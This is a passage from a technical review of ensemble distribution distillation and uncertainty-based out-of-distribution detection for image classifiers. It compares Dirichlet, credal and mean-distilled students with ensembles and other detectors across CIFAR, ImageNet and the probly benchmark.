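| Same as teacher network | Latest sample | 0.412, 80.3% | 0.452, 72.0% |
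| Same as teacher network | Running average | 0.409, 84.7% | 0.447, 89.0% |
| Larger | Latest sample | 0.408, 76.2% | 0.415, 68.1% |
| Larger | Running average | 0.401, 82.6% | 0.408, 83.5% |

Enlarging the student always improved its fit to digits and worsened its detection of letters. The Dirichlet student's AUROC ranged from 68.1% to 89.0%, but the version that scored 89.0% had one of the poorest fits to the digits, so a developer who chose a student by its performance on familiar data would not have chosen it. The best student was still ten points below the teacher.

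Across all the data sets and both kinds of target, however, a larger student had a higher epistemic AUROC in 20 of 24 comparisons. For the convolutional networks, the gains were mostly between two and six points. The four exceptions are the ones in the table, and they all come from the combination of network and data where the student had the most to learn from the teacher.

In the CIFAR-10 rows, the students nearly match or even exceed the teacher's AUROC. An exact copy would have the same AUROC as the teacher, so a student that scores higher has made errors that happened to help. The students' errors were sizable. On CIFAR-10 test images, the Dirichlet student missed the teacher's expected entropy by 0.328 nats on average, and the other student missed it by 0.146. The teacher was also a weak detector. On LSUN, its total uncertainty reached an AUROC of 79.0%, and its epistemic uncertainty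 did worse.

Vadera and colleagues report that the expected-entropy student beat the Dirichlet student in 75% of their OOD comparisons. Most of this advantage comes from total uncertainty, where the expected-entropy student won 21 of 24 comparisons. On epistemic uncertainty, which distribution distillation is supposed to preserve, it won 14, lost nine and tied one. The AUROC tables give no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of one or two points between the students mean little. The tables also include no ordinary network trained on the labels alone, so readers cannot tell from them whether either student detects unfamiliar inputs better than such a network's softmax confidence does.

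Another experiment tested whether the students rank familiar inputs in the same order as the teacher. Vadera and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 test images and scored how well the student's 20 most uncertain images agreed with the teacher's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the settings of the first AUROC table, the expected-entropy student scored between 0.93 and 0.95 for total uncertainty and between 0.89 and 0.92 for epistemic uncertainty. The lower epistemic scores would be expected if the student computes epistemic uncertainty by subtracting one imperfect estimate from another. Ranking errors matter in monitoring because familiar inputs that rank too high become false alarms.

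### Copying the weights

The generator that Wang and colleagues built in 2018 copies the teacher's weights instead of its outputs, so it avoids the problem of the transfer set. They report that this form of distillation incurs no loss. Vadera and colleagues list the 2018 work among studies that used several ensemble statistics for tasks such as OOD detection.

A generated network responds to an unfamiliar image according to its weights, just as a sampled network does, so the generator's training leaves no region of the input space where the outputs are unconstrained. The generator can still fail by producing weights that are too similar. If it did not reproduce the random spread of the border weights, for instance, the generated networks would agree on a letter that the SGLD samples disagree about. The claim that nothing is lost is therefore more plausible here than it would be for a student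 that copies outputs. But the method still needs many networks for each prediction, so the result supports using distillation to reduce the storage a posterior needs and is only weak evidence about a student that runs once.

### From many small networks to a few large ones

A teacher of 100,000 networks is only possible if each network is small, which limits how far the results generalize. Vadera and colleagues say that they chose their architectures for illustration and did not aim for the state of the art. On CIFAR-10, their teacher had a negative log-likelihood of 0.671 with all 50,000 labels. Malinin and colleagues got 0.25 with a single ordinary VGG-16, a much larger network. The small networks make many mistakes on photographs like those they were trained on, and their uncertainty about these photographs may hide differences that would matter in a stronger model.

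Later studies mostly used smaller teachers so that they could use better networks. Malinin and colleagues moved from the spirals to an ensemble of 100 VGG-16 networks, and a Dirichlet student trained with auxiliary images came within about a point of that ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10. Hydra used a teacher with 50 members, and credal distillation used one with five.

A small teacher makes it harder to measure what the student loses by copying, because the teacher is a rough estimate of the average over many networks. On the spirals, the ensemble of ten networks misclassified 12.63% of the test points, compared with 12.37% for the ensemble of 100. The Dirichlet student of the ten-network ensemble misclassified 12.52%, fewer than its teacher.

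## Image benchmarks with deep ensembles as teachers

Studies of larger image networks nearly all follow one design. Researchers train a classifier on one image set, compute its uncertainty on test images from that set and from another, and report the AUROC. They test an ordinary network trained on the labels, an ensemble of such networks, and the ensemble's students. According to *probly* (2026), researchers mostly use this test as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because an input from an unseen distribution is the clearest case of ignorance. For deployment, the comparison between the student and the ordinary network matters most. A single-pass student takes as much compute to run as the ordinary network, so distillation is worthwhile only if the student detects unfamiliar images better.

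### A teacher of 100 networks

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks on each of three image sets and distilled each ensemble into one VGG-16. The OOD test images came from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, and no model was trained on them. The last column shows students that were also trained on the ensemble's predictions for auxiliary images from the other CIFAR set. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over three training runs except for the teacher, which was trained once.

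| Trained on | OOD images | Uncertainty | Single network | Teacher | Mean-distilled student | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, auxiliary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | Total | 91.3 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 94.4 |
| | | Epistemic | – | 94.4 | – | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Total | 88.9 | 91.8 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 91.3 |
| | | Epistemic | – | 91.4 | – | 88.8 | 90.6 |
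| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | Total | 75.6 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| | | Epistemic | – | 88.4 | – | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Total | 70.5 | 76.6 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 77.7 |
| | | Epistemic | – | 81.7 | – | 77.2 | 80.5 |

On CIFAR-10 without auxiliary images, the mean-distilled student was worse than an ordinary network, and the Dirichlet student was about as good as one. With auxiliary images, the Dirichlet student nearly matched the ensemble. The images alone don't explain the improvement, because a mean-distilled student trained on the same images scored only 88.6% on LSUN.

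The ensemble helped much more on CIFAR-100, where separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty also improved detection. On LSUN, the teacher's epistemic uncertainty reached 88.4%, 12.8 points above the single network. The Dirichlet student kept about two thirds of that advantage, or 85% with auxiliary images. Single networks misclassify 30% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 8% for CIFAR-10, so their predictions are uncertain for many familiar images, and a detector that uses total uncertainty flags those images by mistake. Malinin and colleagues expected the separation to help most on data with high aleatoric uncertainty, and say that these image sets have little.

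The networks trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet don't fit this account. They misclassified 42% of their test images, yet on LSUN the ensemble scored 69.7% by total uncertainty and 69.3% by epistemic uncertainty, compared with 67.5% for a single network.

The advantage of epistemic uncertainty also disappeared when Malinin and colleagues used a stronger architecture. An ensemble of wide residual networks misclassified 15.6% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 26.3% for the VGG-16 ensemble. They tested it on four OOD sets for each of the two CIFAR sets, and total uncertainty outperformed epistemic uncertainty in all eight comparisons, by four to five points on CIFAR-100. Against Tiny ImageNet, the entropy of a single wide residual network reached 83.9%, higher than the 81.7% that the 100 VGG-16 networks achieved with epistemic uncertainty. They report no students for the stronger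 ensemble, so the best evidence for distribution distillation comes from a weak architecture, which they chose for simplicity.

A student distilled from an ensemble of 20 networks did better than one distilled from five, but ensembles of 50 or 100 brought no conclusive gain. A developer can therefore use a teacher of about 20 networks, which takes much less compute to train than a larger one. The result also suggests that beyond about 20 networks, the student or its transfer set limits performance.

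The performance of comparison models trained to treat the same auxiliary images as unfamiliar depended heavily on the choice of images. The CIFAR-10 model scored 95.7% on LSUN, better than the ensemble. The Tiny ImageNet model, which had CIFAR-10 as its unfamiliar examples, detected CIFAR-100 images perfectly but scored only 63.7% on LSUN, worse than an ordinary network.

### Credal students and a second test of Dirichlet students

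Wang and colleagues trained 15 ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, drew 15 different ensembles of five from them, and distilled each ensemble into a credal student, a Dirichlet student and a mean-distilled student. Two randomly drawn ensembles share 1.7 networks on average, so the 15 runs are not fully independent. The table gives AUROCs for photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set), with total uncertainty first and epistemic uncertainty second. The ResNet-50 networks had been pretrained on other images.

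| Model | VGG-16 | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.44 / – | 93.55 / – | 87.60 / – |
| Teacher, five networks | 91.53 / 89.99 | 94.89 / 89.50 | 88.76 / 87.63 |
| Mean-distilled student | 91.07 / – | 94.02 / – | 89.21 / – |
| Dirichlet student | 90.96 / 90.94 | 88.75 / 86.80 | 87.45 / 87.77 |
| Credal student | 92.51 / 93.56 | 94.80 / 96.69 | 88.81 / 88.73 |
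| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.12 / 51.42 | – | 86.51 / 50.76 |

In the headline result, on VGG-16, the credal student's epistemic uncertainty scored 93.56%, compared with 89.99% for its teacher's. The teacher's total uncertainty scored higher, at 91.53%, which cuts the student's lead to two points, about the size of the student's spread across runs (2.17). On ResNet-18 the credal student had no lead, and the mean-distilled student was the best detector.

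The epistemic uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout did no better than guessing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity among its runs. They also report an area under the precision–recall curve of 74.72% for dropout, but a random detector would get about 72%, the share of OOD inputs in the test. The OOD set, SVHN, has 26,032 test images, while CIFAR-10 has 10,000.

A second test used CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. With VGG-16, the credal student's epistemic uncertainty scored 96.51%, the same as the teacher's total uncertainty. These images show familiar classes in altered form, so the test measures how well a model detects covariate shift, not new classes.

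The Dirichlet students did badly in this replication. When Wang and colleagues trained them with the same settings as the other students, including a fixed temperature of 2.5, they classified only 74.56% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly on VGG-16 and 61.15% on ResNet-50, compared with about 92% for the single networks. This failure is consistent with the tests by Malinin and colleagues, who had found that the temperature must start at 5 or higher. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained Dirichlet students with the original recipe, including the high starting temperature and the annealing, and the table shows these students. Their accuracy was 91.13% on VGG-16, slightly below a single network, but 80.38% on the pretrained ResNet-50, with a spread of six points. Malinin and colleagues' own VGG-16 student had been slightly more accurate than a single network. The method can work, but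 it needs tuning for each architecture, and on a new one a developer should expect to check the accuracy before looking at the uncertainty.

### Self-distribution distillation

Fathullah and Gales trained a compact DenseNet, with 100 layers and 800,000 parameters, on CIFAR-100. They could not distill a DenseNet ensemble into an ordinary Dirichlet student, because the ensemble's networks were so confident on their training images that distillation became unstable. They were, however, able to train a DenseNet with self-distribution distillation, which replaces the ensemble with noisy passes through one layer.

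They also built an ensemble of five self-distilled networks and distilled it into two students. One predicts a single Dirichlet. The other predicts a normal distribution over the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, so sampling from it produces many Dirichlets. The table gives AUROCs for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, in that order.

| Model | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.8 / – / – | 81.8 / – / – |
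| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.3 / 78.9 / 72.4 | 81.6 / 83.1 / 68.3 |
| Self-distilled network | 80.7 / 80.8 / 80.0 | 86.0 / 87.7 / 81.2 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 82.9 / 83.4 / 79.2 | 87.2 / 86.8 / 85.0 |
| Its mean-distilled student | 81.0 / – / – | 79.8 / – / – |
| Ensemble of five self-distilled networks | 84.8 / 85.0 / 83.5 | 89.9 / 91.7 / 85.1 |
| Its Dirichlet student | 83.2 / 83.4 / 86.4 | 88.4 / 88.5 / 87.6 |
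| Its student with sampled Dirichlets | 83.9 / 85.7 / 80.7 | 85.3 / 90.1 / 74.5 |

Self-distillation gained four points on SVHN and one on LSUN over an ordinary network when inputs were scored by total uncertainty. The SVHN gain is within the variation between training runs, since the ordinary network's result varied by ±6.0 points over five runs. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.7%, and the self-distilled network needed 2.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.5 for an ensemble of five.

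Aleatoric uncertainty was often the best detector in these experiments, although in theory epistemic uncertainty should be. The self-distilled network separated SVHN from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 87.7% using aleatoric uncertainty and 81.2% using epistemic uncertainty. This agrees with Wang and Aitchison's argument that a spread-out prediction can indicate that no label applies. The best score was epistemic for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, total for the wide residual networks and usually aleatoric for the self-distilled ones. This makes monitoring awkward, because an operator has to choose a score before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

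### Does mean distillation help or hurt?

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Malinin and colleagues found that a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction detected out-of-distribution images worse than an ordinary network, by 2.3 points on LSUN and 2.0 on Tiny ImageNet. Wang and colleagues used the same training set, architecture and distillation temperature (2.5), but found that such a student did better than an ordinary network, by 1.6 points on SVHN.

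Their experiments differ in several ways, and neither study varied them one at a time. Malinin and colleagues used a teacher of 100 networks and Wang and colleagues one of five, and they tested on different OOD images. The training recipes may also matter. Malinin and colleagues used 50% dropout for their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks but 30% for the students, and trained the students for twice as many epochs. Part of the distillation effect they measured could therefore come from a difference in regularisation. Wang and colleagues used the same optimiser and number of epochs for all their VGG-16 models.

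The OOD data can't be the whole explanation. For CIFAR-100 against LSUN, mean distillation lowered the score by 1.8 points in the study by Malinin and colleagues, but raised it by 1.2 points in the study by Fathullah and Gales, who used a DenseNet and a five-model teacher. On SVHN, Fathullah and Gales found a drop of 2.0 points. Malinin and colleagues also found gains for students trained on Tiny ImageNet, of 1.2 points on LSUN and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. They mention two earlier studies that found improvements in very different set-ups.

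All these differences are between −2.3 and +2 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. Mean-distilled students therefore probably detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as ordinary networks, with details of training deciding whether they do slightly better or worse. Malinin and colleagues found a possible cause of the losses. In their histograms, the mean-distilled students matched the teacher's total uncertainty on familiar images but were consistently less uncertain than the teacher on unfamiliar ones. The exception was the CIFAR-100 student with auxiliary images, which matched the teacher on both.

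### A thousand classes

Ryabinin and colleagues could not get a Dirichlet student to begin to converge on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with the original likelihood loss, because the unlikely classes dominate its gradient. The formula for the gradient with respect to the logit $z_k$ shows by how much:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \alpha_k\Big(\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln \pi_k^{(m)}\Big)$$

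Ryabinin and colleagues consider a student that starts with every $\alpha_k = 1$, and a teacher that gives the top class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, each unlikely class has a log-probability of −16.1, and $\psi(1) - \psi(1000)$ is −7.5. The gradient is therefore 8.6 for each of the 999 unlikely classes and −7.5 for the top class. In magnitude, the summed gradient of the unlikely classes is about 1,150 times that of the top class. With ten classes the ratio is 27. Under the ordinary cross-entropy loss it is always 1, because the gradients of all the logits sum to zero.

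The proxy Dirichlet that Ryabinin and colleagues fit instead has the ensemble's mean prediction $\hat\pi$ as its average, and its concentration is

$$\beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2R}, \qquad R = \sum_k \hat\pi_k\Big(\ln \hat\pi_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln \pi_k^{(m)}\Big)$$

where $R$ is the average KL divergence from the mean prediction to the members' predictions, known as the reverse mutual information. For 1,000 classes, a disagreement of $R = 0.1$ gives a concentration of 4,995, and a disagreement a hundred times smaller gives one a hundred times larger. They also add 1 to every parameter, which keeps the training stable.

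Their teacher had ten ResNet-50 networks. They tested it on four sets of images. ImageNet-O, which they call the hardest, contains images from unknown classes. The other three contain familiar classes in unusual form: images that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), corrupted images (ImageNet-C) and artistic renditions (ImageNet-R). Epistemic uncertainty here means the reverse mutual information.

| OOD images | Single network | Teacher, total / epistemic | Mean-distilled student | Dirichlet student, total / epistemic |
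|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 54.6 / 62.7 | 48.4 | 52.0 / 53.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 85.8 | 88.8 / 86.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 / 84.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 79.9 | 82.0 / 77.5 | 80.8 | 80.1 / 76.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 83.0 | 86.1 / 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.7 / 81.4 |

Ryabinin and colleagues conclude that the Dirichlet student closely matches the ensemble on every set except ImageNet-O, but on the other sets the student loses most of the ensemble's advantage over a single network. The ensemble beats a single network by only two to three points on those sets, and the student trails the ensemble by about two. The student's total uncertainty kept 33% of the advantage on ImageNet-A, 10% on ImageNet-C and 23% on ImageNet-R. The mean-distilled student did slightly better on all three.

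ImageNet-O is the only set in the table that tests for new classes, and there the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty scored 12 points higher than a single network. The Dirichlet student kept 2.5 of those points. As a control, Ryabinin and colleagues computed the scores directly from the proxy Dirichlets, without a student, and got 62.9%, as good as the ensemble's 62.7%. A Dirichlet can therefore hold the information needed for detection. The student lost most of the gain because it did not predict the right Dirichlets for images unlike its training data.

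In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), a Dirichlet student with 102 classes was worse at detecting unknown network traffic than every other model compared. The study used the proxy target because the original loss was unstable, and capped the target concentration at 10,000. By the formula for $\beta_0$, every input on which the members' disagreement falls below 0.005 gets this same capped target. The detector used the energy score, which adds up the exponentials of the logits and so depends mostly on the student's concentration, which the cap distorts. The paper cautions against reading the result as a refutation of distribution distillation, since its ensemble members disagreed little to begin with. It also attributes the teacher's advantage to the teacher's internal features rather than its logits. If so, a student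 that copies only outputs could not acquire that advantage.

### Teachers that agree on the training images

A common problem in distillation is that the teachers disagree little on the training images. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) addresses this by perturbing each training image so that the teachers' outputs diverge, then training the student on the perturbed image.

Suppose two ensemble members both have a logit gap of 5 on a training image. Each is 99.3% confident, and the mutual information is zero. A small change to the image might raise the gap to 7 in one member and lower it to 3 in the other. Their confidences become 99.9% and 95.3%, and the mutual information rises to 0.015. By matching the members' outputs on both versions of the image, the student also learns how each member's output changes between them. The 2021 study interprets its method as approximately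 matching the networks' derivatives with respect to the input.

The students in that study were compact ensembles whose members share most of their weights. Perturbation made them more diverse and narrowed the performance gap to the teacher. However, according to the study, all the teachers must still be trained, and a student's capacity limits how much perturbation can help. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) refines the method by choosing perturbations that make the teachers disagree while the student's members still agree, because the student has the most to learn there. In an ablation, this worked better than considering only the teachers' disagreement.

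The method is of limited use for OOD detection. A perturbed photograph of a cat is still very close to the original, so the student learns how the teachers' predictions differ near the training images, but not how they differ on a house number or an unknown animal.

### When a student scores higher than its teacher

Several students scored higher than their teacher ensembles, including the credal student on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The Dirichlet student of Fathullah and Gales reached 86.4% on LSUN by epistemic uncertainty, compared with 83.5% for its teacher. With auxiliary images, the CIFAR-100 student of Malinin and colleagues reached 83.6% on LSUN by total uncertainty, compared with 82.4% for its teacher. These results need an explanation because distillation aims to copy the teacher.

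Some comparisons used different uncertainty measures for the teacher and the student. Wang and colleagues measured the teacher's epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and the student's by the credal entropy gap, which is more sensitive to a single network that differs from the rest. They could have computed the credal measure for the teacher too, because the intervals come directly from its five predictions, but their comparison doesn't include it. It is therefore unclear how much of the student's lead is due to the choice of measure.

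The explanation is different for the Dirichlet students. In their histograms for OOD images, Malinin and colleagues found that these students were consistently more uncertain than the ensemble, which they attributed to the fitted Dirichlets being too wide. On familiar images, the ensemble members nearly agree and the Dirichlet fits well. The excess width therefore raises uncertainty mostly on unfamiliar images, which widens the gap in uncertainty between them and familiar images.

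A student's errors in copying the teacher can raise the AUROC or leave it unchanged. Suppose the teacher's epistemic uncertainty is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 on three familiar images and 0.05 and 0.20 on two unfamiliar ones, which gives an AUROC of 83%. A student that copies the three familiar values exactly but overestimates both unfamiliar ones by 0.06 has an AUROC of 100%. A student that outputs half the teacher's value on every image still has an AUROC of 83%.

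A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the student is a faithful copy, and a student that scores below its teacher may be a closer copy than one that scores above it. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the two models' uncertainty image by image, including on unfamiliar images, which few of these studies report. The case for distillation rests partly on the argument for Bayesian averaging, which is that plausible networks disagree far from the data. If a student succeeds through a systematic error, that argument doesn't explain its success, and the test results are the only evidence that it works. The Dirichlet students' error helped on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will help on other images.

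A single network can detect unfamiliar images better than an ensemble. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), a model trained on CIFAR-10 without a teacher scored 91.58 at detecting house numbers in a single run, while an ensemble of five networks scored 84.77. The two were nearly equal at detecting CIFAR-100 images, and the ensemble was slightly better at classifying CIFAR-10 images and spotting its own mistakes.

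## Comparisons with other detectors and doubts about what the scores measure

Studies of distillation usually compare a student with its teacher and an ordinary network, but many other detectors are available. The software package *probly* implements a wide range of uncertainty methods and includes a benchmark that tests them under the same conditions.

### Twenty-three methods under one protocol

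The developers of *probly* started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adapted it to each of 23 methods, and trained every version three times. For near OOD data they used SSB-hard, whose 49,000 images show new classes that are easy to confuse with the known ones, and NINCO, whose 5,879 images people checked one by one for known classes. The far OOD data were photographs of species and textures. They repeated the test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each method used the epistemic measure from its original paper. The table gives AUROCs in percent for a selection, near OOD first and far OOD second:

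| Method | How it works | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One run | 77.7 / 77.9 | 87.2 / 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble | Mutual information of ten networks | 78.3 / 82.0 | 90.1 / 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | Class intervals from the same ten networks | 80.0 / 82.8 | 91.8 / 95.2 |
| Laplace approximation | Gaussian around one network's trained weights | 78.5 / 82.1 | 86.8 / 90.1 |
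| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 runs of one network | 77.3 / 78.0 | 83.8 / 89.4 |
| SubEnsemble | One body with ten linear heads | 68.1 / 73.3 | 50.2 / 49.8 |
| Temperature scaling | One network with rescaled logits | 78.8 / 80.3 | 87.4 / 91.9 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) | Density of one network's features | 68.1 / 79.8 | 89.9 / 93.5 |
| Evidential deep learning | Dirichlet output trained on labels | 73.5 / 74.3 | 86.1 / 89.0 |
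| Posterior network | Dirichlet output from class densities | 54.7 / 56.4 | 83.7 / 88.7 |
| Decalibration | Class intervals from one network | 64.4 / 67.8 | 61.6 / 60.0 |

On ImageNet, seven of the 23 methods beat the single network on both near and far OOD data: the deep ensemble, the Laplace approximation, temperature scaling and four credal methods that each train ten models. They gained 0.6 to 2.9 points on near data and 2.4 to 4.9 points on far data. The ImageNet figures may understate the ensemble's benefit, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of training. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started separately, the ensemble gained 2.9 points on near data, compared with 0.6 on ImageNet.

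None of the 23 methods is a distilled student, so the benchmark doesn't show how distillation ranks, but its results do give a limit on what a student could gain. A student that perfectly copied the ten ImageNet networks and used the credal score would beat the single network by 2.3 points on near OOD data and 4.9 points on far OOD data.

Wang and colleagues found that their credal student beat its teacher ensemble, but they scored the student by the credal entropy gap and the teacher by mutual information. The benchmark adds the missing comparison by using the credal wrapper in *probly*, which applies the entropy gap to the ensemble itself without further training. On CIFAR-10, changing only the measure raised the AUROC by 1.7 points on near OOD data and 2.4 on far OOD data. Much of the student's lead could therefore come from the measure.

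### Choosing a measure for the task

Mutual information is one of several ways to measure disagreement among the members. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a family of measures from losses that score probability forecasts. Total uncertainty is the expected loss when predicting with the members' average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss still expected after learning which member is right, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. With the log loss, total and aleatoric uncertainty are entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information. The Brier loss, which adds up squared errors, and the zero-one loss, which counts only wrong labels, give other values.

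Suppose one member outputs (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.6, 0.4). The mutual information is 0.143 and the Brier version is 0.076. The zero-one version is zero, because both members favor the first class and knowing which one is right would not change the predicted label.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100, scenes and house numbers, using ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation to estimate uncertainty. Mutual information beat the other two epistemic measures in all nine comparisons, leading the Brier version by 0.4 to 1.3 points and the zero-one version by 4 to 13.

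Other tasks favoured other measures. In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The best order in which to decline inputs is provably by expected loss, so the matching score is total uncertainty, computed with the same loss that measures the errors. In active learning, where the model picks the examples that people should label next, the zero-one version of epistemic uncertainty did best. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh had suggested in 2024 that different tasks may need different measures, and these results clearly demonstrate it. Operators should therefore not expect the same score to work for catching both misclassified images and unknown objects.

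The OOD detection result compares only epistemic measures, so it does not show that mutual information beats total uncertainty, which won with the wide residual networks of Malinin and colleagues. The entropy gap also beat mutual information in *probly*. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier themselves warn that an AUROC reflects both the quality of a measure and the kind of shift in the test data, and they cite the objection of Li and colleagues that common detection methods answer the wrong question.

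The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In *probly*, the ImageNet ensemble detected the NINCO images with an AUROC of 84.9% using mutual information and 78.7% using the Brier version. What the student is trained to output also limits the choice. A student that outputs class probabilities and an expected entropy can give only the log-loss measures, whereas a Dirichlet student can also give the others.

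### Dirichlet networks that learn from labels alone

Evidential deep learning and posterior networks both output a Dirichlet distribution, like the student in ensemble distribution distillation, but they learn from the class labels instead of a teacher. On ImageNet, the evidential network scored about four points below the single network, and the posterior network was only a little better than guessing. *probly* presents the results as empirical support for recent doubts that such models represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, including those raised in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022). Hüllermeier is also one of the developers of *probly*.

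One can derive the basic problem from the loss. Suppose that an input has label $k$ with probability $p_k$. The expected cross-entropy under the Dirichlet, which posterior networks use, is

$$\psi(\alpha_0) - \sum_{k} p_k\,\psi(\alpha_k)$$

For an input with two equally likely labels, Dir(1, 1) has a loss of 1 and Dir(50, 50) a loss of 0.698. The loss keeps falling towards 0.693 as the Dirichlet gets tighter, so minimising it removes all epistemic uncertainty, however few examples the network has seen. Taking the logarithm of the average prediction instead doesn't help, because Dir(1, 1) and Dir(50, 50) have the same average and hence the same loss of 0.693. The labels determine only the average, not the spread.

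Designers therefore add a penalty that pulls the output towards the flat distribution Dir(1, …, 1). If the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight $\lambda$, the Dirichlet that minimises the total has the parameters

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda}, \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

This is the posterior a Bayesian would reach after starting with a flat prior and seeing $1/\lambda$ labels for this input. Its concentration does not depend on the size of the training set. With two classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the concentration is 102 whether the network was trained on a thousand images or a million.

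*probly* used a weight of $10^{-5}$ on the entropy term when training the posterior networks, which corresponds to 100,000 labels per input. The entropy term differs from this KL penalty only by a constant. The formula idealises by assuming that the network can output any Dirichlet for any input. It also doesn't apply exactly to *probly*'s evidential network, which used a squared-error loss. But that network's penalty also needed a weight, which was 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

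The best defence of these networks is that a detector only needs to rank inputs. If a network assigns the same concentration to every familiar input and a lower one to unfamiliar inputs, its AUROC is perfect, even though none of its values measures ignorance. Posterior networks are designed to separate inputs this way. They estimate the density of each class in a small feature space and give inputs far from all classes a concentration near the minimum. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network was only one to two points below the single network, and it beat Monte Carlo dropout on near OOD data.

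The collapse on ImageNet may also have a practical cause, since a posterior network must fit a separate density model for each of 1,000 classes in only 16 dimensions. *probly* does not test which explanation is right, so its results are good evidence against using these methods on many classes but weaker evidence for the theoretical criticism.

### Whether the criticism reaches distillation

Distribution distillation changes the part of the training that the criticism concerns, because the members' predictions do contain information about the spread. The table compares the Dirichlet that labels would produce, using the formula with $\lambda = 0.01$ and equally frequent labels, with the maximum-likelihood Dirichlet for two members:

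| Predictions of the two members | Trained on labels | Distilled from the members |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) | Dir(51, 51) | Dir(50, 50) |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | Dir(51, 51) | Dir(12.5, 12.5) |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | Dir(51, 51) | Dir(0.244, 0.244) |

All three pairs have the same average, so training on labels can't separate them. The distilled Dirichlet gets wider as the members move apart. Doubling the difference between them, from the first row to the second, divides the concentration by four. The calculation uses no weight chosen by the designers, so the criticism does not apply to a student on its transfer inputs, as long as the student fits its targets.

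It does apply where designers set the spread themselves. In self-distribution distillation, more noise in the final layer produces a wider Dirichlet, so the amount of noise plays the role of $\lambda$. A training temperature above 1 also changes the spread, but makes the Dirichlet narrower. At the temperature of 2.5 that Vadera and colleagues kept throughout training, the members in the last row become (0.86, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.86), and the fitted Dirichlet tightens from Dir(0.244, 0.244) to about Dir(0.84, 0.84). The distilled student also has no target away from the transfer inputs, so its concentration there is as arbitrary as that of a network trained on labels.

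A student can also copy a teacher whose spread is a poor estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. *probly* tested this with images that several people had labelled, comparing the distribution of their labels with the networks' predictions. Ten networks trained on each data set gave an interval for each class, from the lowest probability to the highest, which are the same intervals that a credal student learns. The intervals contained the annotators' distribution for 2.9% of microscope images of mouse bone, 23.3% of magnetic resonance scans and 29.6% of synthetic shapes. The intervals on mouse bone had an average width of only 0.14, so the networks' predictions were much closer to one another than to the annotators' distributions.

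This test is demanding because every class has to lie within its interval, with a tolerance of 0.005. About 15 people labelled each mouse-bone image, so their vote distribution is a rough estimate. The result still means that the size of an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty can't be taken as the size of its error, even if the uncertainty ranks the inputs correctly.

### Cheaper scores from one network

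The strongest competitors of a distilled student also run once per input but need no teacher. One of them, DDU, fits a Gaussian to each class in the feature space of a trained network and flags an input if its features have low density under all the classes. During training, a constraint on the size of the weight matrices stops the network from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same features. On CIFAR-10, one such network nearly matched the ensemble of ten on near OOD data (89.9% against 90.1%) and beat it on far OOD data (93.5% against 92.8%). The developers of *probly* recommend DDU to users who need an efficient method.

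On ImageNet, DDU still beat the single network by 1.9 points on far OOD data, but it trailed by 9.6 points on near OOD data. With 1,000 classes, a new class that resembles a known one can easily land in a region that known images already fill. Li and colleagues found the same overlap between cats and dogs. Mutual information from an ensemble performed better on near OOD data, which is the benchmark's best argument for distilling an ensemble when unfamiliar inputs will closely resemble familiar ones.

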